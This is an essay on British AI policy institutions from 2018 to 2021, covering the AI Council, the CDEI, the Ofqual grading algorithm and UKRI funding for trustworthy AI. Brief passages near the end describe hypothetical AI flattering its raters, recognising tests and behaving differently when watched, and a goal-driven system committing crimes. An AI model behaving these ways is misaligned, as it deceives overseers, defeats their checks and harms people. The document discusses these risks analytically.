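| Adoption across the country | 11. Help organisations of every size buy and use AI with confidence. 12. Support AI start-ups. 13. Improve the public sector's ability to invest in AI. 14. Use AI to help reach net zero emissions. 15. Use AI for defence and security. 16. Use AI to improve healthcare. |

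Most of this extended the Sector Deal, as the Council acknowledged when it urged the government to "double down" on what had worked. It thought demand could justify five to ten times as many graduate-level AI training places as the Hall–Pesenti review had proposed. Members worried that Britain was falling behind on funding. Germany had committed €3.1bn to its AI strategy up to 2025, and France had promised €1.5bn up to 2022.

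The Council mainly asked for a national AI strategy that would increase investment for "a decade and beyond". It admitted that the government could not carry out all 16 recommendations at once, so ministers would need a strategy to set priorities and dates. This was sensible, but the Council avoided the hardest choices by not ranking or costing its recommendations.

Some members also led organisations that stood to gain. Smith ran the Turing Institute, for which the Council wanted assured funding, and several others ran or invested in start-ups. The terms of reference barred members from using the Council to promote private interests, and a committee of leading AI experts could hardly have avoided every overlap of interests. Even so, a call for more AI funding from people in the industry is weaker evidence of need than the same call from outsiders.

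The Roadmap's recommendations do not mention AGI, but in the summary the Council advised planning for "the next 10-50 years", a much longer period than ministers had considered in the Sector Deal. It also suggested a moonshot to develop safe, ethical and explainable AI, which it said would speed up AI's use in many industries. An official worried about extreme risks could have found support in either passage, but the Council was arguing for making AI trustworthy enough to be widely adopted.

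It is uncertain how much the Roadmap influenced the 2021 strategy. The Lords had separately asked for a five-year AI strategy at the end of 2020, and in February 2021 ministers said they were considering the Council's version. RUSI, a defence and security think tank, had also run workshops for senior officials on a single cross-government strategy, with support from the intelligence agency GCHQ and the CDEI. RUSI's *UK Government's Future UK AI Strategy* suggests that the workshops probably affected the timing and content of the government's plan. The Council worked most closely with the officials drafting the plan, so its influence was probably the greatest of the three.

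In spring 2021 Council members led round tables to advise the Office for AI, which also planned events with business groups such as the CBI and techUK. The Council then ran an online survey with the Turing Institute and received over 400 responses. It had aimed the survey at people already involved in AI, so the results do not represent public opinion. The timing also limited what the survey could change, because officials were already presenting the strategy's "emerging themes" in May, before the survey opened, and the results came out in early September. On 9 September the Office showed the Council the strategy's three main aims (AI Council, 2021), less than two weeks before publication.

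### Whether the joint model worked

The joint model worked well for writing guidance and gathering evidence for a strategy. Before 2018 no team in Whitehall worked solely on AI. Once the office existed, officials, companies and researchers knew which team to contact. Its two parent departments, BEIS and DCMS, linked it to industrial policy and data policy respectively. It could also draw on the Council's contacts at almost no cost, since members were unpaid.

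The Office for AI was much weaker when another department had to do something it had not planned. The office had no budget independent of its parent departments and no power to enforce its own guidelines. The Lords wanted a Cabinet committee to direct AI policy, which would have brought together ministers with budgets. The government answered only that a future strategy would consider the idea. The 2021 strategy made the office responsible for coordinating work on long-term AI risks, but the office could only ask other departments for help.

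Both bodies ended after the government reorganised its departments in 2023. On 7 February it created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology from parts of BEIS, DCMS and the Cabinet Office, as DSIT confirmed in a freedom of information reply, so AI no longer needed a unit shared between two departments. The AI Council met for the last time on 21 June and discussed where Britain should focus its research on AI safety (AI Council, 2023). The UK government's *AI Council* (2023), published on 7 July, explained that members' terms were ending and that a wider group of advisers would replace the Council, alongside a new taskforce working on AI safety. The terms of reference would have allowed most members to serve until 2025, so the government chose to close the Council rather than renew it. The Office for AI was still running the Council's secretariat that June and later became part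 of the new department's AI Policy Directorate, according to the UK government's *Office for Artificial Intelligence*.

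## The case for public trust and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The Office for AI and the AI Council worked mainly to get more organisations using AI. The third new body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), was set up to advise ministers on how to make that use safe and fair enough for the public to accept. Digital secretary Matt Hancock linked this aim to economic growth in his foreword to DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018), writing that "trust in data underpins a strong digital economy".

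### The argument for trust

People rarely choose whether an algorithm screens their job application or estimates their risk of reoffending. Often they don't know it has happened, and if they do, they can't see the reasons. People who think such systems are unfair can refuse to share their data, avoid the service or press politicians to ban it. The most valuable uses would suffer first, because they tend to need large amounts of personal data and to affect people's lives directly. The *CDEI AI Barometer* (2020) includes a fairer justice system and better tracking of disease among its examples. It adds that companies also hold back when they expect opposition, so on this view growth depends on good rules.

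DCMS was worried about problems that already existed. Companies could use data to manipulate what people bought or read, automated decisions could be opaque and unfair, and a few large firms held vast amounts of data. Britain had well-established regulators and a reputation for handling difficult technologies carefully, so ministers thought it could attract data companies by being a place where the public trusted such companies.

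The harms also had a long history. The CDEI's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) recounts that in 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality found a British medical school had used a computer program biased against women and applicants with non-European names.

The weaker part of the argument is the claim that better governance increases trust and that greater trust increases use, which ministers mostly assumed. In polling for the bias review, 57% of people knew that organisations used algorithms to help make decisions about them, and only 19% of those people objected in principle to a "fair and accurate" algorithm. This suggests little hostility to algorithms as such, but the question was about an algorithm that already had the qualities people doubted.

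### How the CDEI began

Nesta, an innovation foundation, proposed a machine intelligence commission in February 2016. In June 2017, the British Academy and the Royal Society called for a new body to oversee the use of data, and the Conservative manifesto that year included a commitment on data ethics. The government announced the CDEI in the November 2017 Budget, partly because of the academies' recommendation, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement on Centre for Data Ethics* (2017).

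Some researchers close to the extreme-risk view were also pleased. CSER, the existential-risk centre at Cambridge, published a welcoming statement from Stephen Cave, who ran its sister organisation, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Cave said they had long supported the idea.

The CDEI's tasks were to look for risks and gaps in regulation, identify good practice, and advise the government when to act. It would not regulate anyone, because DCMS thought existing regulators should enforce any new rules. DCMS proposed six themes for its work: targeting, fairness, transparency, liability, access to data, and intellectual property. The remit also included horizon scanning, and DCMS wanted the centre to anticipate long-term issues that needed early action. AGI could have qualified as one, but none of the six themes directed the centre towards it.

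More than 100 organisations and individuals responded to the consultation, according to DCMS's reply, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018). Some businesses complained of too much focus on ethics and too little on innovation. Charities and academics worried that a centre with close links to industry would struggle to challenge unethical practice. DCMS answered that ethics and innovation supported each other, though it told the centre to watch for conflicts of interest.

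Roger Taylor, the founder of a healthcare data company, became chair in July 2018. DCMS's *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics* names 11 other members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the machine-learning researcher Adrian Weller and the fertility expert Lord Winston. Two more, Baroness Rock and the Bishop of Oxford, had sat on the Lords AI committee. The board was broader than the AI Council and had more members who worked on ethics professionally. Its budget was small. Taylor told MPs in February 2019 that he had £2.5m for the next 12 months, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

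From the start, the CDEI was only partly independent. Its staff were DCMS civil servants, and Taylor had to agree each year's work with the digital secretary. In return, DCMS promised to answer the centre's main recommendations within six months and to lay its annual report before Parliament. It also promised to put the centre on a statutory footing. Ministers could redesign the centre by announcement while it was an expert committee, but once it had its own Act of Parliament, they would need new legislation to change its duties and powers. DCMS thought the statutory body might also need the power to request information from companies and public bodies.

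### What the CDEI studied

The Chancellor commissioned the centre's first two studies in the October 2018 Budget. One was on online targeting, the use of data about people to decide which adverts, posts and products they see. The CDEI published that review in February 2020, with recommendations for government, regulators and industry, according to a summary on the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation blog. In one of its examples, software set to maximise engagement for a given cost showed job adverts more often to men because women were more expensive to advertise to, although nobody had instructed it to prefer men. Each placement mattered little on its own, but thousands of them could reduce women's chances of hearing about a job. The centre later worked with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to policy, on ways to help people make active choices about their privacy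 settings.

The second study, the bias review, came out in November 2020, after the pandemic delayed it. The CDEI looked at recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. It took evidence from the public, interviewed companies and ran polls. It also commissioned RUSI to study police use of data and the AI company Faculty to assess technical ways of reducing bias.

The CDEI found clear evidence that algorithms could repeat old prejudices or create new ones. It was much less sure that algorithms were worse than the people they replaced, whose decisions are harder to test. It also warned that removing race or sex from the data is not enough, since a postcode can stand in for race. Many organisations wrongly believed that data protection law stopped them collecting the data needed to check for such effects.

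Choosing a definition of fairness was even harder. A bank might approve the same share of applicants from two groups, or approve everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above the same threshold. If the groups differ in their average chance of repaying, the bank usually cannot do both. The CDEI concluded that data scientists should not make such choices alone.

Its 17 recommendations were mostly for existing bodies to clarify and enforce existing law. The CDEI saw no need yet for a specialist regulator or new primary legislation. One of the review's three independent advisers welcomed many of the conclusions in the Institute for the Future of Work's *Reviewing bias is welcome, but stopping the amplification of historic inequalities* (2020), but argued that the report did not go far enough. The adviser blamed the terms of reference for centring on the word "bias", which people associate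 with individual prejudice.

### How experts ranked the risks

For the AI Barometer, published in June 2020, the CDEI asked more than 100 experts from industry, universities, government and civil society to compare risks in five sectors. Staff drew up a list of risks from policy and academic writing. Each expert then saw two risks at a time and chose which was more likely or more harmful. This is easier than scoring dozens of risks on a scale, and with enough choices the CDEI could rank the whole list. The experts then discussed the results in workshops.

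| Sector | Some of the most prominent risks |
|---|---|
| Criminal justice | Inaccurate or intrusive facial recognition; bias in sentencing and reoffending tools |
| Financial services | Bias in credit scoring and insurance pricing; more damaging cyberattacks |
| Health and social care | Health misinformation; bias; wider health inequalities |
| Digital and social media | Manipulation and political micro-targeting; the market power of platforms |
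| Energy and utilities | Lost public benefits because companies do not share data; overstretched regulators |

Experts ranked bias highly as a risk in almost every sector. They also rated the failure of consent, where organisations collect and use people's data without meaningful permission, as a medium or high risk in every sector.

None of the leading risks in the Barometer's summary concerns AGI or a loss of human control. The CDEI had used its horizon-scanning remit to ask experts only about risks in particular sectors over the next three years. The omission is therefore poor evidence that they dismissed those dangers, since an expert who thought AGI was 20 years away would have had nowhere to say so. A second edition followed in December 2021, according to the law firm DWF.

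### The exam-grading algorithm

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's school exams because of Covid-19. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, had advised holding them with social distancing or, failing that, delaying them. Calculated grades were its third choice. Education secretary Gavin Williamson chose them anyway and asked that results follow a similar pattern to previous years.

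Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual's model then estimated how many of each grade a school should get, mainly from the school's past results and its current students' earlier exam results, and assigned the grades in rank order. This was a conventional statistical model rather than advanced AI, but it raised the same questions about automated decisions. Ofqual tested 11 or 12 versions and chose the one it considered most accurate.

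A-level results came out on 13 August. The model had lowered almost 40% of teachers' assessments in England by at least one grade, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. After a furious public reaction, the government abandoned the model on 17 August and let the teachers' grades stand.

Taylor, who had chaired Ofqual since December 2016, explained the central problem to the House of Commons Education Committee (*The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services*, 2020). If 1,000 students each had an 80% chance of an A, about 200 would have a bad day in a normal year and get a B. The model had to assign those 200 Bs without any exams, using teachers' rankings and statistics. Even if the total was right, each of the 200 could reasonably complain. Taylor told the committee that "the fundamental mistake was to believe that this would ever be acceptable".

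An outstanding student at a school with poor past results could lose grades because of earlier students' performance. Ofqual knew about these cases, which it estimated at about 0.2% of young people, but left them to the appeals process. Classes of fewer than 15 were too small for the model to handle reliably, so Ofqual gave more weight to their teachers' grades, which were usually more generous. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of top grades rose.

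Whether the model was biased against poorer students is less clear. According to education department figures, the gap between teachers' grades and final grades, at C and above, was 10.42% for students from poorer backgrounds and 8.34% for better-off students. Ofqual replied that the final grade was what mattered, and that differences between groups had changed no more than in a normal year. The Office for Statistics Regulation broadly supported Ofqual, accepting in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, its review of all four UK nations, that the gaps had not widened. But it found that the regulators had published too little in advance, sought too little outside challenge and checked too few individual results. It also thought the widespread belief that the models had hurt poorer students was a key cause of the anger.

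The CDEI had no direct role in assessing Ofqual's approach. It could not demand to see the model, but its terms of reference allowed it to advise regulators. It could have urged Ofqual to publish the method early, or to show people sample results for individual students before results day. The statistics regulator later recommended that the CDEI help write guidance on how to test whether the public will accept a model. But the centre was badly placed to criticise Ofqual because both bodies had the same chair. Dame Glenys Stacey, a former Ofqual chief executive whom ministers had also appointed to the CDEI board, became Ofqual's acting head after the results.

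Journalists quickly noticed that Taylor held both posts. Byline Times' *Exams Watchdog Boss Flouted Concerns on Algorithm Bias* (2020) compared the grading model with the CDEI's 2019 warning about "biases in underlying datasets" and judged that Taylor had ignored his own advice. Steerpike, *The Spectator*'s gossip columnist, made the same point in *Ofqual boss's algorithm malfunction*. The charge is fair on secrecy and small classes, but weaker on overall bias against poorer students. Ministers share the blame for the conflict of interest, since Taylor was already running Ofqual when they put him in charge of the CDEI. He stepped back from final changes to the bias review, left Ofqual in December 2020 and left the CDEI in mid-2021.

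Taylor later concluded, in *Is the algorithm working for us?*, that the algorithm was not biased and had performed its assigned task, but that the task was unfair. This exposes a gap in the CDEI's work. Its bias review had deliberately left out other kinds of unfairness, such as arbitrary decisions, which many students were complaining about.

The case supports the trust view, although ministers turned against algorithms while most of the public did not. By October 2020, objection in principle to algorithmic decisions had risen only from 19% to 23%. But one badly received model was enough to make the government give up on the method, and in January 2021 Williamson promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms".

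### Transparency and AI assurance

The most demanding proposal in the bias review was a mandatory duty on public bodies to publish how they use algorithms in important decisions about people. They would have to explain why they had chosen an algorithm, how it worked within the wider decision and what they had done to make it fair. In February 2021 DCMS told the Lords that ministers promised only to explore a suitable mechanism. That November the Central Digital and Data Office, a Cabinet Office unit, published the Algorithmic Transparency Standard, developed with the CDEI. It made disclosure easier for willing organisations by giving them a common template, with a short explanation for the public and more technical detail for specialists. Departments could try it voluntarily, whereas the CDEI had wanted a duty because reluctant organisations would not volunteer.

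AI assurance means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems so that others can judge whether to trust them. It was meant to help with systems in companies as well as government. Financial audit is similar, in that investors cannot inspect a company's books themselves and rely on an accountant to check them against agreed rules. The CDEI had already suggested licensed auditors and professional qualifications in its bias review, and a group of MPs had proposed a "kite-mark" for AI.

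The CDEI set out its plan for testing AI systems in a roadmap in December 2021. Developers would do some of the testing themselves, and independent firms would do the rest. The firms' customers would include organisations buying AI, but regulators and the people affected by a system would also need the results. A recruiter might commission a bias audit of its software, for example, while a maker of medical devices might need formal certification. The tests would use technical standards from national and international bodies. Many of these standards did not exist yet, and DCMS announced an AI standards hub the next month. Meanwhile, public research funders were supporting academic work on trustworthy AI.

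The plan also appealed to those who wanted AI policy to promote growth, because selling assurance could become an industry. *AI assurance and responsible innovation*, by the Burges Salmon lawyers Varney and Whittaker, quotes the CDEI's prediction that assurance would be "a significant economic activity in its own right".

The value of an audit depends on the standard it applies, and two competent auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same recruitment tool if they used different definitions of fairness. Demand was also uncertain. Large companies buy financial audits partly because the law requires it, and Britain had no general law requiring AI audits. The roadmap was a sensible account of what a market would need. The CDEI could publish guidance and bring people together to build that market, but it could not require companies to buy audits.

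### Whether the CDEI needed independence and powers

When ministers announced the board in November 2018, Labour's Liam Byrne warned that the centre would not stop algorithms "coding old injustices into new injustices" if it only wrote voluntary codes and published best practice. UK Parliament's *World first Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* also records his complaint that the centre had no basis in law to protect its independence.

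Taylor agreed, stressing the importance of a statutory footing at a meeting in Parliament in February 2020, according to Policy Connect, the think tank that organised it. Ministers were by then less committed. In July an MP asked John Whittingdale, the minister for media and data, whether a statutory footing for the CDEI was still government policy. Whittingdale pointed to a forthcoming data strategy and a changing set of institutions in his answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2020). The Lords then asked for the CDEI to write national standards for ethical AI, and ministers replied that they were still considering its future functions.

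On 10 September 2021, 12 days before the National AI Strategy, Whittingdale (2021) announced in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* that the government was "not planning" to put the centre on a statutory footing and that the centre would no longer report separately to Parliament. Its main role would now be to put the government's data and AI policy into practice. Edwina Dunn, the deputy chair, became interim chair of a new advisory board.

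Whittingdale argued that responsible innovation needed hands-on help more than further reports. Taylor had made a similar point in his parting article, *Reflections from Roger Taylor* (2021), where he wrote that work with partners in companies and government had been less obvious than the big reviews but "just as important". The centre later helped the Ministry of Defence draft ethical principles for AI and worked on rules for self-driving vehicles, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. Officials may well listen more to colleagues who help with a project than to a committee that criticises it afterwards.

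This argument supports practical work but does not justify dropping independence, since a statutory body could also have run pilots. Ministers were right that the existing arrangement suited the centre's new role, but they had chosen a role that no longer required it to disagree with them. The lack of independence mattered in the exam case. An adviser with legal independence, a separate chair and the power to request information might not have changed Williamson's mind, but it could at least have examined the model and published its concerns before results day.

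The advisory board's terms ended in September 2023, and the government chose to draw on experts from across its new science department instead. The Bishop of Oxford, an original member, had asked about the centre's future, as Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023) records. In February 2024 the CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a name that DSIT's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* said would "more accurately reflect its mission".

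## Public research funding for trustworthy and reliable AI

The CDEI wanted developers and auditors to test AI systems, but many of the tests did not exist yet. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes most of Britain's public research money, funded some researchers to try to develop them. Most of the work it funded on trustworthy AI concerned systems such as driverless vehicles, robots and medical software, and very little mentioned AGI.

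### How the money reached researchers

BEIS funded UKRI, which worked mainly through research councils, each covering a group of subjects. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) covered most AI research. Ministers could set broad priorities, but expert panels generally chose the projects.

Public funding paid for projects through grants, for individual researchers and usually their teams through fellowships, and for several annual intakes of students through doctoral centres. Ministers also counted the doctoral centres as skills policy. The Alan Turing Institute received money from EPSRC and ran some programmes on UKRI's behalf.

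Larger research ideas that crossed disciplines could compete for the Strategic Priorities Fund, which spent £831m on 34 programmes, on subjects from air pollution to modern slavery. *Final Evaluation of the UKRI Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF)* (Rosemberg, Brown and Yordanova, 2026) found that the fund benefited from not belonging to any one council. Councils reported being less protective of their budgets than usual and more willing to back the best idea. Research on trustworthy AI suited the fund well, since deciding whether people can rely on a driverless car takes lawyers and psychologists as well as engineers.

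### Trustworthy Autonomous Systems

EPSRC ran the fund's main programme on the subject, Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS). The programme grew out of an EPSRC scheme called Big Ideas, according to UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched*. UKRI defined autonomous systems as technologies, from algorithms to robots, that can make independent decisions under varying degrees of human control, learn, and change their behaviour.

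The programme's partners were concerned with more immediate problems than AGI, although that definition, taken literally, covers it. More than 60 organisations joined the programme's central hub, including Boeing, BAE Systems, the BBC and the insurer AXA. The University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists banking, defence, healthcare and self-driving vehicles among the areas of use. The government partners were the Ministry of Defence, DCMS, the Department for Transport and the national security side of the Cabinet Office, according to Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) evaluation* (2026).

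The case for the programme resembled the CDEI's argument about trust. Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub* cites genetically modified crops and fracking as industries that public opinion had badly affected. Autonomous systems therefore had to both pass formal checks and satisfy the people who would live with them.

King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* gives the planned budget as £11.7m for the hub, which was due to start in September 2020, and £3m for each of seven research groups called nodes. UKRI announced six nodes that year:

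- Leicester led the verifiability node, which developed notations that would let researchers check many properties of a system with a range of techniques, according to the University of York's *Trustworthy Autonomous System*.
- York led the resilience node. Computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists from five universities worked on methods for building systems that can cope with disruption.
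- Heriot-Watt led the trust node, which combined robotics with psychology and cognitive science.
- Lancaster led the security node, which received £3,011,796 and ran from November 2020 to April 2024, according to Cranfield University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Security*.
- Bristol led the node on functionality, and Edinburgh the one on governance and regulation.

In February 2021 UKRI (2021) offered up to £3m for as many as four further projects, all on responsibility. One node cost the same amount, so the money may have been meant for the seventh node. According to Autonomy and Verification, a research group's website, one TAS project on responsibility aimed to develop an account of the concept that philosophers could defend, programmers could build in and engineers could check.

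The clearest result came late, in the Department for Transport's Transport AI Action Plan of 2025. Rosemberg and colleagues report that the department used information from the hub in the plan, but their summary does not identify which findings it used or what difference they made.

### The doctoral centre in safe and trusted AI

On 21 February 2019 UKRI announced a doctoral centre in safe and trusted AI, led by King's College London with Imperial College London. It was one of 16 centres that shared up to £100m, an average of up to about £6m each.

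The centre specialised in symbolic AI, in which programmers represent a problem with explicit facts and rules. A hospital system might contain the rule that no patient gets drug B within a day of drug A. Staff can read the rule, and software can check that the system never breaks it. A neural network has no such rules to read, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training. The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *PhD programme* presents explicit models as a way to guarantee that a solution is safe and to explain it to users.

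King's College London called a system safe when researchers could give some assurance that it behaved correctly, and trusted when the average user could have confidence in it. The second definition is weak, since people can have confidence in a system that doesn't deserve it.

Some students worked explicitly on alignment. Jazon Szabo, from the first intake, contributed a paper on value alignment to a 2022 conference on multi-agent systems, according to the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *Training the next generation of experts*. In 2023, fellow student Matt MacDermott co-wrote the best-paper winner at TARK, a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge.

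### The Turing fellowships

The £46m Turing AI Fellowships had supported 25 researchers by October 2021, according to the list in the UK Government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*. The Turing Institute ran the first round in 2019. UKRI then chose 15 mid-career fellows in November 2020 and five senior fellows in October 2021.

Five of the 25 appear, from their project titles and research areas, to have worked mainly on robust or trustworthy AI. They included Yarin Gal, who planned public competitions to make AI safer and more robust, and Adrian Weller, a CDEI board member who worked on fairness, explanation and robustness in health and justice. Ivan Tyukin studied how to certify AI systems and correct their errors, and Zoubin Ghahramani worked on robust machine learning.

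The fifth was Philip Torr, who received £3,063,356 to make neural networks more reliable, according to the University of Oxford's *Turing AI Fellowships*. Networks already detected fraud and helped to steer cars, but they had surprising weaknesses. Michael Wooldridge, also at Oxford, received £3,625,312 for computer models of many interacting agents, which he hoped would explain "flash crashes", in which markets suddenly collapse. His project was closer to economics than to AI safety, although it also dealt with harm that no single program is designed to cause.

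The government's list describes projects but not their findings, so the scheme's most concrete result is its growth. Rishi Sunak, as Chancellor, announced another £20m to double the number of senior fellows, and UKRI appointed five more in 2023 and 2024. The expansion shows that ministers liked the scheme, but it is not evidence that the fellows made AI safer.

### The Turing Institute's own work

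The largest AI programme that the Turing Institute ran for the Strategic Priorities Fund cost £38.8m, slightly more than the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme. Its purpose was to apply AI to engineering, health, science and the justice system, partly through digital twins, computer replicas of real objects such as bridges or engines.

The institute's safety and ethics work was mostly guidance. It wrote a guide for public bodies in 2019 and worked with the Information Commissioner's Office on *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which gives practical advice to organisations that have to explain an automated decision to the person affected. The UK government listed this advice among the Sector Deal's achievements but did not give its cost separately. By September 2021 the institute was also adding workbooks to the 2019 guide and helping the government find out whether regulators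 had the skills to assess AI.

### What "trustworthy" meant technically

Researchers used four main ideas, and most projects combined several of them.

Verification means proving that a system obeys a stated rule. Engineers describe the states a machine can be in and how it moves between them, then write down the rule, such as "the robot arm never moves while the guard is open". Software searches every reachable state for a violation, or proves that there is none. Unlike testing, which samples a few situations, a proof covers every situation in the model. It does not cover a sensor failure that the engineers forgot to include.

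Robustness means that small changes to the input do not change the answer. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign should not make a network classify it as a speed limit sign. If a network f recognises image x as a stop sign, it is robust at x, within a margin ε, if f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ no larger than ε. The definition covers only changes within the margin, so a network can meet it and still fail in weather that was absent from its training data.

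Explanation means giving people usable reasons for a decision. This is fairly easy for a rule-based system, but for a neural network, researchers usually have to build a simpler account of what the network did, and that account may be wrong.

Human oversight means that a person can monitor the system and step in. Bayesian machine learning, the field in which Gal and Ghahramani work, can help because its methods estimate how uncertain an answer is. A program that reads medical scans can then send the doubtful ones to a doctor. This fails if the program gives a wrong answer with high confidence or the doctor has stopped checking.

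### How this differed from alignment research

All four ideas are useful for aligning more capable systems. A developer who cannot tell what a model is doing, or stop it, has little chance of correcting its goals. But UKRI wanted autonomous systems "to function as expected for their purpose", which takes the purpose as given. Alignment researchers also ask whether developers gave the system the purpose they intended.

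If an AI system has learned to flatter its raters, making it robust would only make the flattery more consistent. A verifier could check its answers against a formal rule, but nobody has a formal rule for honesty. A good explanation might expose the flattery if someone looked for it. Human oversight caused the problem, because the raters preferred flattering answers.

The gap widens as systems become more capable. Most testing relies on a system behaving the same way in a test as in use, but a capable enough system might recognise the test and behave differently. Oversight depends on the overseer being able to tell good work from bad, which is harder when the system knows more than the overseer. Anyone preparing for AGI had to address both problems, though engineers of delivery robots could reasonably ignore them.

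### How much went to trustworthy AI

In the 2021 strategy, the UK government put its investment in AI since 2014 at more than £2.3bn. Much of this was not for research. The strategy itemises about £1.19bn, including £372m invested in AI companies, £250m for an NHS laboratory that helps hospitals adopt AI and £250m for self-driving vehicles. Only about £146m of the itemised sum was for doctoral centres and fellowships.

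| Spending | Amount | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| All government investment in AI, 2014 to 2021 | More than £2.3bn | The government's own total, which mixes research with business investment, health and transport |
| Trustworthy AI, narrow count | About £37m | TAS at its official cost (£33.9m) plus Torr's fellowship (£3.1m) |
| Trustworthy AI, broad count | About £86m | TAS, all £46m of the fellowships, and an average share (£6.25m) for the King's and Imperial centre |
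| Alignment or AGI safety | Unknown, but not zero | No programme in the Strategic Priorities Fund or item in the government's list has this title; some doctoral work falls under the rows above |

On these figures, trustworthy AI received between 1.6% and 3.7% of the total. The narrow count leaves out four of the five relevant fellows, while the broad count includes fellows who studied astronomy and cancer. Both leave out ordinary EPSRC grants and the Turing Institute's guidance. The percentages are rough because some TAS money was for work after 2021 and the government's total may not include the programme.

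Alignment research could be counted more carefully. To measure spending on eight government priorities, Technopolis took key words from the summaries of 730 grants in the Strategic Priorities Fund and searched 130,246 other UKRI grants for them. The search found 805 cybersecurity grants outside the fund, but AI safety was not one of the eight priorities. A search for "alignment" would also return genetics projects that compare DNA sequences, and it would miss research on the same problem that was described as robustness.

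### The National AI Research and Innovation Programme

In the 2021 strategy, the government promised that UKRI would launch a National AI Research and Innovation Programme to coordinate AI funding across all the councils. The programme had five aims: to develop new AI technologies, back adventurous ideas, train and keep researchers, connect research centres around the country, and help businesses and public services adopt AI. The first aim included developing the technical ability to make AI "responsible and trustworthy".

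In the passage on long-term risk, the government added that the programme's "emphasis on AI theory will support safety". This claim has some merit, because if researchers understood why a neural network behaves well on examples it has never seen, they could better predict when it will fail. But the same understanding would help companies build more powerful systems, and theorists who are free to choose their own questions may not work on safety.

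The National AI Strategy also took a broad view of theory, listing energy-efficient AI, difficult data, reasoning, the way people and AI work together, and the mathematics behind the field. It did not list alignment, and it set no budget or target for safety. Elsewhere, it placed the programme's work on trustworthiness beside "acceptability" and "adoptability", which suggests that the main purpose of this work was to get people to use AI. This was a very weak commitment on AGI, since UKRI could have kept the promise without funding any project on the subject.

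The government scheduled the launch for "the next 12 months and beyond", so UKRI had no firm deadline. In 2023, after ChatGPT had changed the politics of AI, UKRI announced £31m for a consortium on responsible and trustworthy AI, nearly as much as the whole Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme, according to its *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*.

### Whether the research helped with later AI safety

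These programmes can be read as laying the foundations for Britain's later work on AI safety. The best evidence is the people they trained, such as Richard Willis, a student at the King's and Imperial centre who went on to a project funded by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, according to UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *Student news*. Universities also built on the work. On the eve of the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, UKRI (2023) announced 12 more doctoral centres, including one on dependable AI for robotics at Heriot-Watt and Edinburgh, which had both led TAS nodes. York, which had led another, also gained a UKRI doctoral centre in safe AI.

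The other reading is that the funding did not go to research on the systems that came to matter, which were large language models. These neural networks, trained on enormous amounts of text, had little in common with the rule-based programs that students at King's and Imperial were learning to verify. TAS concentrated on machines with a defined job, while a chatbot will attempt almost anything a user asks for.

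At least four of the 25 Turing fellows funded by UKRI worked on language, including Mirella Lapata, whose project was called "Teaching Machines To Reason Like Humans". Judging by their titles, these projects aimed to make AI better at using or understanding language, and the fellows who specialised in robustness worked separately.

The timing excuses some of this. In May 2020, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, the model that showed many researchers what scale could do. Southampton announced the TAS hub the next month, so the applicants could hardly have planned around GPT-3. The excuse is weaker for the National AI Research and Innovation Programme, because ministers described the rise of language models and "compute-intensive" AI in the same strategy but did not direct any of the programme's money towards making them safe.

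The outputs so far support the first reading for people and mostly support the second for methods. Students who learned to reason carefully about what a system might do could move on to newer systems, and at least one did, but there is much less evidence that the methods were carried over. The University of York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)* describes the new centre as Britain's first multidisciplinary PhD programme devoted solely to AI safety. That claim could be disputed, since King's and Imperial had trained students in "safe and trusted" AI since 2019. However, their centre had taught a particular set of techniques, while York's would start from the problem of keeping increasingly autonomous systems safe for as long as they are in use.

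## The case for preparing for extreme risks from AI

Most UKRI-funded researchers working on trustworthy AI studied machines built for specific jobs, such as cars and robots. Existential-risk researchers were more worried about machines that might one day match people at almost any job, and they wanted the government to start preparing before anyone knew when that would happen. In the first half of 2021, while officials were drafting the National AI Strategy, these researchers gave Parliament and ministers a detailed plan, with cost estimates for many of its parts.

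### Why they wanted to start early

The researchers mainly feared non-aligned AI that people could no longer correct. In *Three lines of defence*, his evidence to a House of Lords inquiry in January 2021, Ord described a very capable system with the simple goal of maximising the money in a bank account, which might commit crimes to achieve that goal.

Ord, an Oxford philosopher, put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about one in six. He put the chance of one caused by unaligned AI at about one in ten, three times his figure for engineered pandemics and 100 times his figure for nuclear war or climate change. An existential catastrophe either kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's potential, so a nuclear war from which humanity recovered would not count. Ord told the Lords that these were "rough personal estimates" and that other experts would differ.

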